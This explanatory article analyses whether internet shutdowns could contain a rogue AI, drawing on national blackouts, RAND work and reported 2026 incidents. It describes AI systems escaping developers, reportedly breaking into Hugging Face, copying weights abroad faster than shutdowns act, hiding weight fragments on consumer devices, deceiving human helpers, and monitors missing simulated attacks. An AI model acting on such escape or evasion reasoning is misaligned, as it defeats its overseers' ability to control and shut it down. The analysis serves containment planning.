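Egypt, India, Myanmar and Iran host little of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates national shares from customs records and domestic production figures. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined. The US and Chinese governments are therefore the best placed to isolate an AI system, but neither has ever taken its whole country offline. If copies of the system had already spread abroad, shutdowns in both countries might not be enough to isolate it.

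### Where the computers are

The concentration of AI hardware makes part of the problem easier. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. The largest single site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, draws 1,246 megawatts. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent as much computing capacity. Many of the other big American sites are in Texas, Ohio and Virginia. The US government could reach most of this hardware through a handful of companies, without interfering with the network.

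Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a public database that covers 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of global capacity. The rest is harder to find, partly because some chips are smuggled. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, though the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total capacity.

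A computer's location is also a poor guide to who is using it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that people can use many of these systems remotely, through cloud services. If the United States cut its links abroad, a company in Nairobi that rents chips in Ohio would lose access to them, but the model on those chips would keep running.

### Counting the carriers at the border

When Syria went offline in November 2012, Cowie, of the routing company Renesys, tried to work out which other countries could also be cut off. He counted the providers in each country that connected directly to a foreign provider. In *Could an Internet Blackout Happen In Your Country?*, posted on Gizmodo, he explains this count as roughly the number of phone calls, legal orders or attacks needed to disconnect a country from the rest of the internet.

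He counted companies because the number of cables can be misleading. Syria had four cables, and in eWeek's *Syria Outage Sheds Light on U.S. ‘Kill Switch’ Concerns* Cloudflare's chief executive says it was unlikely that somebody had cut all four at once. A government that controls the company at the end of the cables can disconnect the country without cutting them. Cuba opened two undersea links in 2013, but one company still controlled all the internet traffic that crossed the border.

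Cowie (2013), in *Internet Infrastructure*, later checked the ranking against records of outages since January 2012. The table's last column gives the number of countries that lost at least 90 per cent of their networks at some point in that period.

| Providers at the border | Risk of disconnection | Countries in 2012 | Examples | Had a national outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Severe | 61 | Myanmar, Syria, Libya | 12 |
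| 3–9 | Significant | 72 | Egypt, Iran, Uganda | 3 |
| 10–39 | Low | 58 | India, China, Afghanistan | 2 |
| 40 or more | Resistant | About 32 | United States, Canada, Netherlands | 0 |

Cowie concluded from the absence of outages among the resistant countries that a sufficiently complex national network no longer has a kill switch. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only about 3 per cent of the low-risk countries had an outage, so if the resistant countries had been exactly as fragile, there would still have been about a one in three chance of seeing none among them. There is also no sign that any government in the resistant group had tried to shut down its network. The two low-risk outages, in Bangladesh and Lebanon, came from cable cuts and cable maintenance. Many of the countries that went down were small islands, so the test mostly shows that small networks break easily.

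The ranking is also out of date in places. Cowie wrote in 2012 that the government in Kabul could not turn off Afghanistan's internet because it came through so many satellite companies and neighbouring countries, but in late September 2025 the Taliban cut off almost the whole country for about two days.

A bigger weakness is that the count treats all providers alike. Egypt had several at its border. As Cowie noted, its government needed days to find the last connections, but nearly all the routes had gone on the first night. Iran was in the same group and later built a filter at its gateway that could discard most traffic centrally. CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego, points out that the ranking models only one scenario, in which a government orders local operators to shut their international links.

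Other measures take size into account. Roberts and Larochelle, in *Mapping Local Internet Control*, looked for the smallest set of autonomous systems that connects to 90 per cent of a country's internet addresses, and found that it was small in every country. Leyba, Edwards and colleagues (2019), in *Borders and Gateways*, simulated the paths that traffic would take across each border and counted how many of the busiest border networks it took to cover 90 per cent of them. If a country's three busiest border networks carry 50, 30 and 15 per cent of the paths, the count is three. Over ten years, most national boundaries became more pronounced by this measure or stayed the same, even though countries had built a lot of new infrastructure.

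*Quantifying Nations' Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (Gamero-Garrido, Carisimo and colleagues, 2021) identified 34 countries where a single network could see the traffic bound for more than 40 per cent of the country's addresses. A country can therefore have many providers but depend heavily on a few. A government that wants to keep large numbers of people offline mainly needs to control those few, but to isolate an AI system it would need to control the smaller providers too.

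### American law and American carriers

The president's strongest legal power is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. Congress extended it to wire communications in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Once the president has proclaimed a state or threat of war involving the United States, he may close any facility for wire communication, remove its equipment, or put the facility under government control and compensate the owner. The Act's broad definition of wire communication plausibly covers internet cables. No president has used the power to close the internet, so the courts have not had to decide how far it extends.

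The threshold for radio is lower. The president can close radio stations, which could include mobile towers and satellite ground stations, in a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency. An AI system that escaped from a company's laboratory would fit the word "emergency" much more easily than the word "war". On a plain reading, the president could therefore switch off phones more easily than the fibre that runs into data centres, even though cutting the fibre would do more to stop an AI.

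In 2010 three senators, Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper, introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order the operators of critical infrastructure to take protective measures for 30 days at a time. Critics called it a kill switch bill. Lieberman reinforced that criticism when he told CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed the same ability. The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the president a much blunter power and that their bill would make him less likely to use it. The bill passed in committee but never reached a vote of the full Senate. In February 2011, just after Egypt's shutdown, the sponsors introduced a new version that explicitly denied anyone in the government the authority to shut down the internet, but it also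 failed.

The United States does have a working procedure for shutting down mobile networks. After the London bombings of July 2005, authorities in New York switched off mobile service in road tunnels in case somebody used a phone to set off a bomb. The following year the federal government adopted Standard Operating Procedure 303 to govern such decisions. A state's homeland security adviser or the federal Department of Homeland Security makes the request. A federal coordinating centre asks questions to check that the request is genuine, then contacts the carriers in the area. The same centre later passes on the instruction to restore service. The procedure can cover one tunnel or a whole metropolitan area. Most of the text is secret, so outsiders can't tell how fast it would work. It closely resembles India's district shutdowns and doesn't affect fixed lines.

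Cowie thought a president could not enforce a national cut, at least not quickly. There were too many independent companies to coerce, and shutting down the large ones would still leave what he called "a deep pool of persistent paths to the global Internet". Vermeer is a little less sceptical. He suggests in passing that the country might be isolated if every big American backbone company withdrew its routes at once, though he thinks it would be hard to make them all do so.

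These views are compatible if Vermeer means most traffic and Cowie means all of it. The big carriers could probably cut most Americans' foreign connections in an evening if they had instructions ready and chose to obey. Egypt's operators had carried out two trial cuts and could lose their licences if they refused, whereas American carriers would have good reason to go to court first. A company's private fibre to its own data centre in Ireland would also keep working even if a phone company withdrew its routes.

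### China

China's position in the low-risk group is the oddest result in the ranking, and Cowie thought it might surprise readers. A dozen or more border providers give little protection if they all answer to the same government. Regulations dating from 1996 require China's international traffic to use gateways that the state provides, and a few state-owned carriers handle nearly all of it. Writing around 2010, Roberts and Larochelle found tens of millions of Chinese internet users for each network that acted as a point of control, compared with hundreds of thousands in Russia.

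That government has kept a region larger than most European countries offline for longer than any national shutdown described so far. After deadly riots in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, on 5 July 2009, the authorities cut off internet access, international phone calls and text messages for the region's roughly 22 million people. Local sites, including those of banks and the regional government, stayed reachable, so Xinjiang had a small domestic network years before Iran's worked properly. At the end of December the authorities restored access to two state news sites, then to others a few at a time. Full access returned on 14 May 2010, after a little over ten months. People who badly needed a connection took the train to the neighbouring province of Gansu, much as Kashmiris later did to Banihal.

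*The internet's weakest links* (2013) concluded from the Renesys ranking that the most vulnerable countries are not necessarily autocracies or war zones. That is true of accidents, but the Xinjiang shutdown suggests that the kind of government matters a great deal for deliberate cuts.

China has also shown, perhaps by mistake, that it can disrupt traffic nationwide without calling network operators. In the early hours of 20 August 2025, its filtering system disrupted almost every connection between China and the outside world on port 443, which encrypted web pages normally use. GFW Report, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, found that the disruption lasted 74 minutes. The equipment sent both ends of each connection a forged instruction to close it. Its behavior didn't fully match that of any filtering device the group already knew, so this may have been a test of a new device or an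 existing one with the wrong settings.

Such a block would feel like a shutdown to most people, but it would be a poor way to contain an AI system, because the other ports the group checked kept working and a program could switch to one of them. Two computers can also ignore forged hang-up messages if both are set up to do so. To isolate the country fully, China would have to discard the packets, as Iran does. It has the central control to do that, and Leyba and colleagues note that it also filters inside provincial networks, which could help it separate one region from another. But nobody outside the government knows how completely or how quickly China could cut off 1.4 billion people, since it has never tried.

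### Vermeer's three ways to cut the whole internet

In his RAND paper of November 2025, Vermeer assumes that an AI has already spread around the world and threatens imminent catastrophe. He considers only measures with global reach that the United States could carry out alone at short notice. He told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without thinking through how they would work.

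One option is to shut down the internet, and he examines three ways to do it. His section on this option doesn't draw on any national shutdown, although governments have tried versions of two of the methods.

Tier 1 providers are the backbone companies that can reach the whole internet by exchanging traffic with one another for free. If all of them stopped announcing their prefixes (blocks of IP addresses) at once, nearly everything would become unreachable. They could also filter out everybody's routes and ignore their neighbours' withdrawals, so that traffic kept flowing towards dead ends. Something like this happened by accident during a 2020 outage at the American carrier CenturyLink.

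Another possibility is to attack the certificates that BGPSec, a newer security scheme, uses to check routing announcements. These trace back to five regional registries. Whoever controlled the certificates could revoke those of the big carriers, and networks that used BGPSec would then reject the carriers' routes, but hardly any networks use it. In a 2022 survey of operators who already took an interest in routing security, only 15 per cent had even reviewed or tested an early version.

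There is no official list of Tier 1 providers, and Vermeer thinks most are outside the United States. The number of networks that matter is probably in the dozens. *Few Throats to Choke* (2018) identified 30 key networks that lay on about 90 per cent of the paths to the most popular websites. Disconnecting them would not necessarily cut off those websites, because routers look for another route when a network disappears and sometimes find one. Vermeer says that cutting off everything would mean disconnecting about 200,000 autonomous systems, but that looks too high, since Leyba and colleagues counted just over 60,000 in 2019.

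The plan works only if the US government can take control of nearly all Tier 1 providers at once, an AI cannot build fast routes through smaller networks, and the providers can stop routing quickly once told to. Vermeer doubts the second condition most. The national shutdowns make the first seem at least as doubtful. In Egypt and Myanmar, the government could use laws, licences or soldiers against each operator, all within its own territory. The US government has none of these means of control over a carrier's routers in Stockholm or Mumbai.

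The third assumption holds up well, because Egypt's operators withdrew most of their routes in about 20 minutes. Egypt's shutdown also suggests that Vermeer worries too much about monitoring systems noticing such a large anomaly and automatically undoing or filtering it. Those defenses protect against an impostor's announcements, but outsiders can't restore a network's prefixes once its owner stops announcing them.

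**Shutting down the root servers.** Thirteen root servers sit at the top of the domain name system and tell other servers where to look for endings such as .com. Twelve organisations operate them, using nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of these operators are headquartered in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The operators could shut the servers down or make them give false answers. Vermeer considers this route more tractable than the first because the US government has power over most of the operators and the other three are in allied countries.

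If the internet's directory of names were switched off, little would happen at first. Many servers keep copies of recent answers or of the whole root file, and Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. Even then, an AI could manage without names, because a program can store the numerical addresses of other machines or try possible addresses until one responds. The Conficker worm was doing this in Egypt in 2011, and it was far simpler than any modern AI system. Switching off the directory would mainly stop people from using the internet, including those trying to deal with the AI.

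Physically cutting the whole internet would mean disconnecting its exchange points and the landing stations of undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points with at least two connected networks, or more than 1,500 by another count. Undersea cables carry more than 99 per cent of traffic between continents, and over 600 are active or planned. Vermeer thinks disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement, and calls a complete physical cut impossible in any useful amount of time.

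A partial cut is more realistic. A few exchanges, in cities such as São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and London, carry a disproportionate share of traffic. Vermeer thinks that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. He also cites an estimate that 50 to 70 per cent of all internet traffic passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, in 2016. That seems implausibly high, because a lot of traffic in Asia and Europe doesn't need to pass through Virginia.

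The assumption that traffic would have nowhere else to go is weak. Big companies have private links and undersea cables that bypass the exchanges, and satellites bypass both exchanges and cables. Cowie gives a small example of successful rerouting. In October 2012 an Iranian carrier lost its connection through Turkey, and machines that relied on it stopped responding by that path for several hours. Traffic took other routes, and Iran's arrangements with its foreign carriers were unaffected. Cutting a cable is most effective where everything runs through one building, as most of Egypt's cable circuits did in 2011, but no single building carries the whole world's traffic.

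Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to work fully and that all would do severe damage. Even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without removing it from the machines it was on. Another option, a strong electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the ground, might damage electronics, but covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions, which other nuclear powers might mistake for an attack. He considers AI programs that hunt down the rogue AI, or use up the computing power it needs, relatively more promising, but they are speculative and could themselves get out of control. He argues for prevention and for planning with other countries in advance.

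### If governments acted together

Vermeer is pessimistic largely because he assumes the United States acts alone. If governments had agreed on a plan beforehand, each could use its existing domestic powers to order its own operators to disconnect. Vermeer prefers coordinated local, regional and national responses to a single global one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, reports on four runs of an exercise in which people playing senior American officials responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted a detailed response plan in place before any such crisis.

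The best argument for coordinated cuts is that every international link has two ends, and the government at either end can close it. A country that can't cut all its foreign links itself is helped by each neighbour that cuts its own. If all countries but one disconnected, that one would be cut off too. If ten refused, they could still reach one another but nobody else. The plan therefore doesn't require every country to agree, or the United States to find every small provider with a foreign connection.

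The cuts would need to happen at nearly the same time. Iran took over two hours in January 2026, Uganda took an evening, and Myanmar's junta needed two weeks to get a few companies to follow the same schedule. Model weights of 720 gigabytes would cross a 10-gigabit link in under ten minutes, and data centres often have faster links. An AI system that detected the first countries going offline would have time to copy itself to the countries slowest to disconnect. About 18 per cent of the world's AI computing is outside the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so that share would be about 3 million, or twice Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2.

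Governments would also want proof that the others had disconnected, since a country that stayed online would avoid the economic damage and might gain from the damage to others. This is hard to check from outside, as Iran showed when its routes stayed unchanged and its gateway sent false replies. Exempt lines would be even harder to detect, and most governments would want some for their armed forces and banks.

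The most serious difficulty is that cutting international links leaves domestic networks intact. If every country cut its international links at the same moment, 72 per cent of AI computing would still be inside the United States, connected by the densest domestic network there is. The cuts could protect Kenya or Japan from an AI running in Texas, but the US government would still have to disconnect the country's data centres from one another or turn them off.

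## What disconnection would do to an AI system

An AI system can use a network connection in four ways. People send it requests and receive answers. Its weights can be sent to another computer, which can then run a copy. Copies can exchange messages and divide up work. And an AI agent, a model linked to programs that carry out the steps it proposes, can act on other people's computers, for example by logging in to a server or sending an email. The uses a shutdown stops depend on where the system runs and where the authorities cut the connection.

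The computing can carry on after any of these cuts. The chips read the weights from disks inside the data centre, and the electricity arrives by a separate cable. A chatbot would mostly sit idle, since it works only when a request comes in. But an agent runs in a loop in which the model proposes a step, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. The loop can continue as long as every step needs only the machines in the building. Some systems would stop anyway because they depend on another company's login service or data, as Iran's digital businesses did, but nobody could rely on that.

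In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, proposed chips that run only with a valid authorisation, according to Axios. If the chips had to renew it over the network, a disconnected data centre would stop once the last authorisation expired. It would stop for everyone using those chips, though, and the institute says today's versions of the technology would need hardening against attempts to bypass them.

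### In the developer's own data centres

If the system runs only in its developer's data centres, closing the outside links ends users' access, prevents the weights from being sent out and stops the system from acting on outside computers. Copies in the same building could still reach each other over the internal network, but staff can turn those machines off too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* calls this relatively straightforward. One company can give the order to its own staff, or a cloud provider can close one customer's account, whereas Uganda's regulator had to write to every operator in the country.

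Shutting down an AI system can mean turning off more than one service. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a blog post from when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, imagines an engineer discovering that GPT-4 was about to copy itself across the internet. OpenAI would have had to close ChatGPT and the separate services through which other companies' software used the model, in several data centres. The post also argues that people probably wouldn't act in time. It compares them to the managers of a rocket launch who kept hoping for a better weather forecast because moving the rocket indoors would have delayed the launch. By the time they were sure a hurricane was coming, it was too late to move the rocket.

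In the incidents of summer 2026, much of the delay came from developers not noticing them. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for four days. Anthropic, another large developer, checked its own past tests only after OpenAI's case became public. It found three incidents since April, so the earliest may have gone unnoticed for about three months. Neither Lieu's office nor Axios reports that any of these models copied its weights to outside computers.

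OpenAI has since changed its procedures. An AI monitor reads the reasoning that agents write out as they work and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, though this is the company's own judgement, made with hindsight. The company eventually wants shutdowns in severe cases to be fully automatic.

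Monitors also miss things. Axios reports that Anthropic tried 40 simulated attacks on its own monitoring, ten times each, and that the monitoring missed 20 of them on every try and caught only 8 on every try. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several weaknesses the company had not known about, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

Lawmakers have concentrated on ensuring that developers can shut down their models. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to build in a "full shutdown" before training a large model. The governor vetoed the bill. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before Congress, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. A companion bill would give them seven days to report a serious incident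 to the Commerce Department. That may be reasonable for an investigation, but a model could get out of the developer's computers in much less time.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Developers rarely publish the size of their largest models, so suppose that a model's weights fill a file of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing the number of bits by the speed of a link gives the copying time. The table also shows the time for a 10-kilobyte message, about 1,600 words of plain text. The times leave out the fraction of a second the signal takes to travel.

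| Link | Speed | One-terabyte file | 10-kilobyte message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast data centre link | 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Office fibre line | 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Modest home or satellite link | 20 Mbit/s | 4.6 days | 0.004 seconds |
| Dial-up modem | 56 kbit/s | 4.5 years | 1.4 seconds |

Most of Egypt's routes disappeared in about 20 minutes, long enough to send one copy of a model over a 10-gigabit link. Iran's traffic took two and a quarter hours to stop in January 2026, long enough to send ten. These figures are upper limits, because the data centre's link might be one of the first to fail. But they suggest that a national shutdown is too slow to stop a model from leaving a well-connected data centre once copying has begun. OpenAI's 30 minutes would be enough for two copies.

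A developer can improve these odds by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 20 megabits per second, less than 0.5 per cent of the file would get out in 30 minutes. The whole file would take about four days and 15 hours, slightly longer than OpenAI's models were reportedly at large.

The limited connectivity left during a shutdown restricts copying far more than messaging. One dial-up line kept open for the whole of Egypt's shutdown could have carried a third of one per cent of the file, or about 330,000 of the messages. A few pages of text are enough for one copy to tell another what to do next, and a command to a remote server is usually much shorter.

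Long blackouts give even poor links time to move a large file. In parts of Iran, jamming at times destroyed 80 per cent of a satellite terminal's packets. A terminal that normally sent 20 megabits per second could then have sent at most 4. At that rate the file would have taken 23 days, and the wartime blackout lasted 87. Several terminals could also each send a different piece of the file. A hundred terminals without jamming would need a little over an hour, but an AI system would first have to get control of them and of a suitable computer abroad. Engineers can also shrink a model's weights by storing each number less precisely, often to about a quarter of the size with some loss of quality, which reduces copying times by the same proportion.

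A slowdown would affect an AI system very differently from a blackout. Kashmir's 2G limit kept mobile connections well below one megabit per second, and even at one megabit the file would take three months to transfer. A government worried only about copying could slow the lines out of its data centres and leave everything else alone. But the slowdown would do almost nothing to stop copies already outside those centres from working together.

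### Copies on other people's machines in one country

The developer can't turn off copies of its AI system running on rented or stolen machines. A cloud provider can, if it knows which customer's machines to check. If nobody knows where the copies are, the government could close the international gateways. Foreign users would then lose access, few copies could get abroad, and computers in other countries would be safe from most of what the copies might do. But over a domestic network like Iran's, the copies could still communicate with each other and attack the country's hospitals and power companies.

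To separate copies of an AI system, operators would have to disconnect domestic customers from one another, as Iranian operators did in January 2026, and discard packets as well as withdraw routes. Each copy could then use only the machines on its own local network. It might keep running for weeks, but it could do very little to anyone outside that network.

Somebody would still have to find the hardware that a rogue AI runs on, which could be very difficult or effectively impossible according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. The paper suggests that tools for recognising AI-written text might help, but they would have little text to examine during a blackout. However, the loss of ordinary traffic could make whatever still crosses the network easier to inspect. Even from abroad, Madory could see the apparent effect of Iran's March 2026 crackdown in the little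 traffic that was left. A copy that sent nothing would not show up in the traffic, but it would not be doing any harm over the network either.

Whether the disconnection comes before the AI escapes matters more than how it is done. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that by the time operators notice an escape, the AI could already be running elsewhere, perhaps as smaller copies on stolen computers. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may not work if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They found no clear threshold in the industry's published safety frameworks for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without a clear threshold, a government would probably spend the first hours arguing about whether to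 act.

### Copies in many countries

If copies of an AI are running in many countries, a national shutdown protects domestic systems from most of the copies abroad. It does not stop those copies from spreading further, working together or attacking everyone else. Vox concludes that destroying a rogue AI might require taking down the internet or large parts of it, and Vermeer doubts that any of his three methods for destroying one would fully work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how the world would shut down a highly capable AI that had copied itself out of its developer's control.

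*Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks who "we" are and how we would agree to unplug something. In a national shutdown, one government decides, but no government has power over operators worldwide.

Smith and colleagues had players face this decision in Robot Insurgency, a two-hour RAND exercise they ran four times in 2025. At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on robots, drones, driverless vehicles, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents acting without human control were responsible. The agents had spread through systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

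In all four runs, the players doubted that the United States could shut down the machines at risk on a wide scale. They wanted to know exactly which systems to unplug first, and realised that the government had no good list and would need help from the companies that made and ran the equipment, some of them foreign. They were more comfortable isolating individual data centres that might be compromised. They thought this was worth doing whoever was to blame, along with strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots.

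Any larger step depended on who had launched the attack. If it was a rogue AI, the players wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before it spread further. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, such as one over Taiwan. They did not think the country could do both. In the story, identifying the attacker took a week, during which one 10-gigabit link could carry the one-terabyte file more than 700 times. Players in every run therefore wanted better ways to trace an attack and a private channel to the Chinese government, set up in advance.

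In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they would need separate, trusted channels to coordinate. Once the players knew they were facing a rogue AI, they discussed ways to attack it, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They did not settle on a plan to disconnect the country.

The exercise is better evidence of how unprepared officials might feel than of what would work. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Players also learned in the second half of the story that the AI had already spread everywhere, so an early cut had little chance of succeeding. Smith and colleagues plan to run the exercise again with more carefully developed options.

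### Containing an AI and removing it

A government that had isolated every copy of the AI would still have to decide when to reconnect. Vermeer leaves eradicating a contained AI to some other method, and Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, explains why eradication must come before reconnection. If the authorities restore the network while the AI is still on the machines, they face the same problem as before the shutdown, as Egypt did with its infected computers in 2011.

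How hard removal would be depends on what went wrong. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control from cases where an AI deliberately works against people. In an accidental case, many AI systems might react to each other too fast for anyone to follow, as trading programs sometimes do in a stock market crash. Cutting the connection between the systems would nearly solve the problem, because the connection is what causes it. Before reconnecting the systems, engineers might only need to switch off whatever let them coordinate. Gruetzemacher suggests automatic circuit breakers for such cases, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast, and says that a breaker that fails should leave the systems disconnected.

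An AI working against people could prepare for disconnection. Gruetzemacher describes one that hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices and reassembles itself when the network returns. He admits that such a system might run very slowly, and it would need access to a great many devices beforehand. But the authorities could not realistically search every phone and laptop in a country, so they could never be sure they had found all the pieces. His surest remedy is to leave some of the cuts in place indefinitely, or to replace the network and computing equipment altogether. He thinks governments are unlikely to do either unless the damage is already close to threatening human survival.

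Iran's government restored services in stages and let approved users online first, which suggests a more practical way to reconnect. A government dealing with an AI could use an allowlist too, inspecting each data centre and adding it only when its machines were clean. Gruetzemacher similarly recommends restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. All this would take time, and the shutdown would do more damage the longer it lasted.

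He also proposes that a government use a measure only when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measure would do. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to an internet shutdown, because estimates of what a day offline costs vary widely and most of the damage from an AI that is still spreading has yet to happen. A government that waited for the two figures to match would probably act too late.

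### How good a guide national shutdowns are

Few people have explicitly compared national shutdowns with disconnecting an AI system. Neither Vermeer nor Smith and colleagues mention Egypt or Iran when they discuss cutting networks. Gruetzemacher takes his models from stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors. Joe Macleod's *Kill switches killed by their target*, an essay on a personal website, lists government internet cuts during unrest as one kind of kill switch, alongside the mechanisms that stop dangerous machines.

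OODA Loop's *Pulling the Plug*, an article in the security trade press, comes closer in substance, although it is about human attackers. It concludes that Iran's blackout of February 2026 was probably a costly illusion of control as a defence against cyber operations. By the time Iran went offline, its enemies had used compromised phone networks and traffic cameras to choose targets, including the Supreme Leader. The case shows that cutting a network can't undo what an intruder has already learned or done, though it doesn't show that an earlier cut would have failed.

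The comparison is weakest because governments have mostly used shutdowns to silence people, and so have tended to spare the equipment that an AI would use. Exempting a stock exchange or a hosting company still leaves a protester's phone cut off, but an AI that had got into one of the exempt machines would be almost unaffected.

By shutting down the internet, a government would also disrupt its own response. As Vermeer points out, people would have to coordinate the removal of the AI without using the internet. Cairo's residents could still call each other on landlines in 2011, but many countries now carry telephone calls over the same networks as internet traffic. In January 2026, Iran's shutdown disabled its own officials' phones. An engineer sent to inspect a data centre might have to drive there with printed instructions and no way to ask a colleague for help.

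In other respects an AI would be easier to isolate than a crowd. A protester needs only a phone, whereas a model with a terabyte of weights would need at least 13 Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, to run at a useful speed. Together those chips draw about 9 kilowatts, which is not much for an office building, but few homes have such equipment, and cutting the power stops it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that copies also need communication and maintenance and may not coordinate reliably, so their number is a poor measure of what they can do together. Smaller models would need less hardware but would probably be less capable.

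An AI might also lack helpers. To get a memory stick onto a plane or a satellite terminal across a border, it would need somebody to carry it, and would have to pay, persuade or deceive that person. This is possible, especially for a system with access to money, but it takes time, and anyone involved might report it.

A government facing a rogue AI could also reverse the usual exemptions. It could leave phones and homes connected, so that people could still call an ambulance and follow the news, and disconnect large data centres until somebody had inspected them. This would hurt businesses that keep their records in the cloud, and many phone apps would stop working. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* warns that once AI is part of power grids, communications and finance, turning it off could do enormous damage to society. But disconnecting a few hundred buildings would be a much smaller cut than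 a national blackout, and would reach more of the machines likely to be running the AI. No government has tried this in any recorded shutdown.
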